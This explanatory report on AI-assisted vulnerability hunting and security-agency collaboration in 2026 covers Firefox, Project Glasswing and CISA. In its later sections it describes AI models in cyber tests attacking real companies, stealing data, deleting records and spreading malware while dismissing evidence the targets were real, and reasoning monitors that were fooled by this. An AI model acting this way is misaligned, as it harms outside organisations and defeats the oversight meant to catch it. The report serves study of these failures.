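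The project is still the clearest case of a security agency giving an AI company something it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic planned to share the approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and other agencies could do the same for other secret subjects. But the project worked because nuclear experts can largely agree on which questions are dangerous, and no agency has a comparable list of questions for manipulation or bad medical advice.

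### 112 reports about Firefox

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic says it scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Of these, 22 described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* gives matching figures and adds that Mozilla had fixed all 22 vulnerabilities by the release of Firefox 148. Many AI-assisted bug reports describe flaws that don't exist, so Mozilla's engineers had reason to be wary. But Anthropic's reports came with small test cases that let the engineers quickly reproduce each problem, and they began fixing the flaws within hours. Some of the flaws were of kinds that fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of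 unexpected inputs, had missed.

At first, Anthropic's staff checked each finding by hand. By the time they had confirmed and submitted the first one, Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. A researcher at Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security. Mozilla could ask for this because it has a security team to sort the reports, which most small software projects don't.

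In the next round, Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified, according to a Mozilla post quoted by Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla said it hadn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, The Next Web reported in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, so the model's advantage was speed and quantity. The count is about 12 times that of the first round, but it doesn't measure how much better the new model is, because Mozilla's team had been working around the clock with AI models since February and may have searched more of the browser.

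The Firefox project is the best-supported success here, because the organisation that had to repair the flaws agrees with the company that found them, and the CVE entries are public. But all of these flaws were in ordinary software. The project shows that AI can help security teams do their existing work, but it doesn't show whether those teams can find and repair flaws in AI.

### Project Glasswing

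In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities so quickly. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations early access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start on one flaw at a time, and Anthropic tried to do the same for thousands of flaws at once.

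Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, most of them in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic didn't say how many of the vulnerabilities the partners found had been patched.

In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company will gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join.

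The first partners had the model to themselves for only about two months. According to Paganini's *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable, a public version of Mythos with cyber safeguards, in early June. The new partners in water and health care therefore got hardly any lead over the public, although Fable's safeguards should have made it less useful to attackers.

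### Thousands of flaws and few patches

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals for this work on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
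| Anthropic or the firms told the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws they knew about from these reports. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low rate: most of the usual 90-day disclosure window remained, it was probably missing some unannounced patches, and maintainers had too much to do. The first reason was weaker by November, though many of the reports were still recent. Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably left out unpatched flaws, so the typical wait is probably longer.

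Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. SC Media reported in March that Anthropic's disclosure policy promises human review, and that the company doesn't send large numbers of reports to one project without the maintainer's agreement. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws, judge how serious they are and write the reports. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without that independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. The projects then have to work out which of those findings are real.

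The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but fewer than that were useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating for 62% of them. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would often have worked on the wrong flaw first.

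Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they have employees to do the work and don't need to persuade a volunteer. Anthropic said that customers of its Claude Security product had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and established security firms such as CrowdStrike, signed an open letter asking AI companies to provide funding and training as well as access to models, according to *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). For open-source software, paying people to make repairs would probably help more than a better model for finding flaws.

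Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The jump at Firefox from 22 flaws to 271 is evidence against his claim, although nobody ran the two models under the same conditions.

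The security company VulnCheck noticed more specific gaps that month. Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories, but its public list had stayed at 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks. The list also lacked the one CVE entry Anthropic had named when it announced the project. That entry is there now. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that it had counted many flaws twice.

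Anthropic can't publish details of unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so for each finding it publishes a hash, a code computed from the full description. Once the disclosure period ends, it releases the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Its list had 7,349 hashes in November. This is a good way to let others check a company's claims later, and AI companies could also use it for jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Until Anthropic releases the descriptions, readers have to take the total and the severity ratings on trust.

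### CISA gets the model late

CISA wasn't among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the NSA was using the model and that CAISI had reportedly been testing it, while CISA had received only a briefing from Anthropic. It was unclear whether staff losses and other turmoil at CISA had caused the delay. The president had also proposed cutting CISA's budget by as much as $707 million.

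DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, but that the White House hadn't set clear rules for how it could use the model. Coordination seems to have been poor, because on 11 June Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, still reported that officials had considered letting CISA scan federal networks with it. Paganini, relaying a Reuters report, wrote that by July a CISA team was searching the government's own code and had found many vulnerabilities. Neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment, and the sources didn't disclose how serious the flaws were or which agencies had them.

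For about two months, CISA, which power companies and banks look to for advice on what to fix first, had less experience with the model than some of the companies it was supposed to advise. Anthropic could have put CISA on its first list, and the White House could have pressed for that. The episode is a small warning about relying on voluntary access, because a company may choose partners that are useful to it or well organised, and an agency in trouble may not qualify on either count. All of this comes from unnamed sources, so it isn't clear who caused the delay.

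### Tests that reached real companies

The worst failures of joint work occurred during safety testing. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It published these cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

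The testing company Irregular had built the environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left them connected to the internet, so Claude didn't need to escape to get online. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation. They didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack, as rules of engagement for a human red team always do. The testers ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. Such tests give the best evidence of a model's abilities, but they are also the ones where a mistake could do the most harm.

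Anthropic and Irregular found the open connection only in late July, although the earliest of the three cases dated from April. Anthropic said that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have exposed the problem sooner. The two affected organisations that it had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Johnson reported that Google and Meta also said their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Many researchers at AI companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer. That is a guess, but nobody can rule it out without searching records as Anthropic did.

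In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar describes the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic as failures of containment, which he says security teams have known how to prevent for three decades. He is largely right about prevention. Anthropic accepts that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an experienced network engineer could have tested whether they were in an afternoon.

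On 4 August UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so this was not a containment failure. AI agents often need internet access to do useful work, so companies can't rely on isolation alone. They also need models that leave other people's systems alone even when they can reach them.

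### Anthropic's second look

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Claude had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three in detail.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
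|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside computers | Kept finding reasons to think it was in a simulation |
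| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, but stopped when it realised it wasn't |

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that would have required them to stop, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The strongest evidence comes from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

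This is worrying, but the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, didn't coordinate with other models and didn't try to hide what they had done. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

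Anthropic also tested new AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, but they caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. The lesson for monitoring tests would be familiar to a security team, since an investigator shouldn't rely on a suspect's own account. The US government's October guidelines warn against depending on AI monitors alone.

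Anthropic was investigating itself and had reasons to play the incidents down. It is a good sign that its second account was harsher on its models than the first, that it published the full Mythos 5 record so others could check the analysis, and that it admitted its tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this serious. But the first account was wrong about the cause, which was the most important question, and readers had no other source to correct it for over a month.

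### Who should check the companies

The outside evaluator Irregular built the environments that failed, and another evaluator, METR, indirectly helped uncover the fourth incident, because Anthropic's staff found the missing records while preparing material to send to METR. The staff then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. An outside investigation can therefore be useful before it starts, because a company that has to hand over its records looks at them more carefully.

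Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and either party can refuse to extend it, though Anthropic says it will allow as much time as METR needs.

Critics told Johnson that AI companies rely too much on small groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and too little on established security firms. The criticism is fair for the summer's failures, which involved an open internet connection, unclear scope and unread logs, all problems that security firms deal with every week. Stifel also wants AI companies to draw on the security community's decades of experience. Small groups may depend on a few developers for access and reputation, which could make them reluctant to criticise those developers.

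OpenAI's account of its work with CAISI, written a year before the dispute, suggests a reply. CAISI's team found a working attack on ChatGPT Agent because it knew about both ordinary security and machine learning. Anthropic's second assessment needed the same combination of expertise. A firm that investigates break-ins could have established which systems Claude reached and what it took, but few such firms could have rerun the model with altered evidence to learn why it kept going. Without those reruns, Anthropic might still be describing the incidents as a configuration mistake.

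The reply justifies using METR, but not METR alone. AI companies already hire security firms when they look for flaws in other people's software. Anthropic, for example, hired six to review its findings for open-source projects. Companies could hire similar firms to inspect their own test environments before each series of tests, and leave the study of the models' behaviour to research groups. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

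The size of the evaluator probably matters less than who chooses it and who controls what it publishes. Anthropic picked its own investigator and negotiated the terms. It could have done the same with a large security firm, which might have been even more eager to keep a wealthy client. A stronger arrangement would let a regulator or an independent board choose the investigator, guarantee access to the records, and require publication of everything that wouldn't help an attacker.
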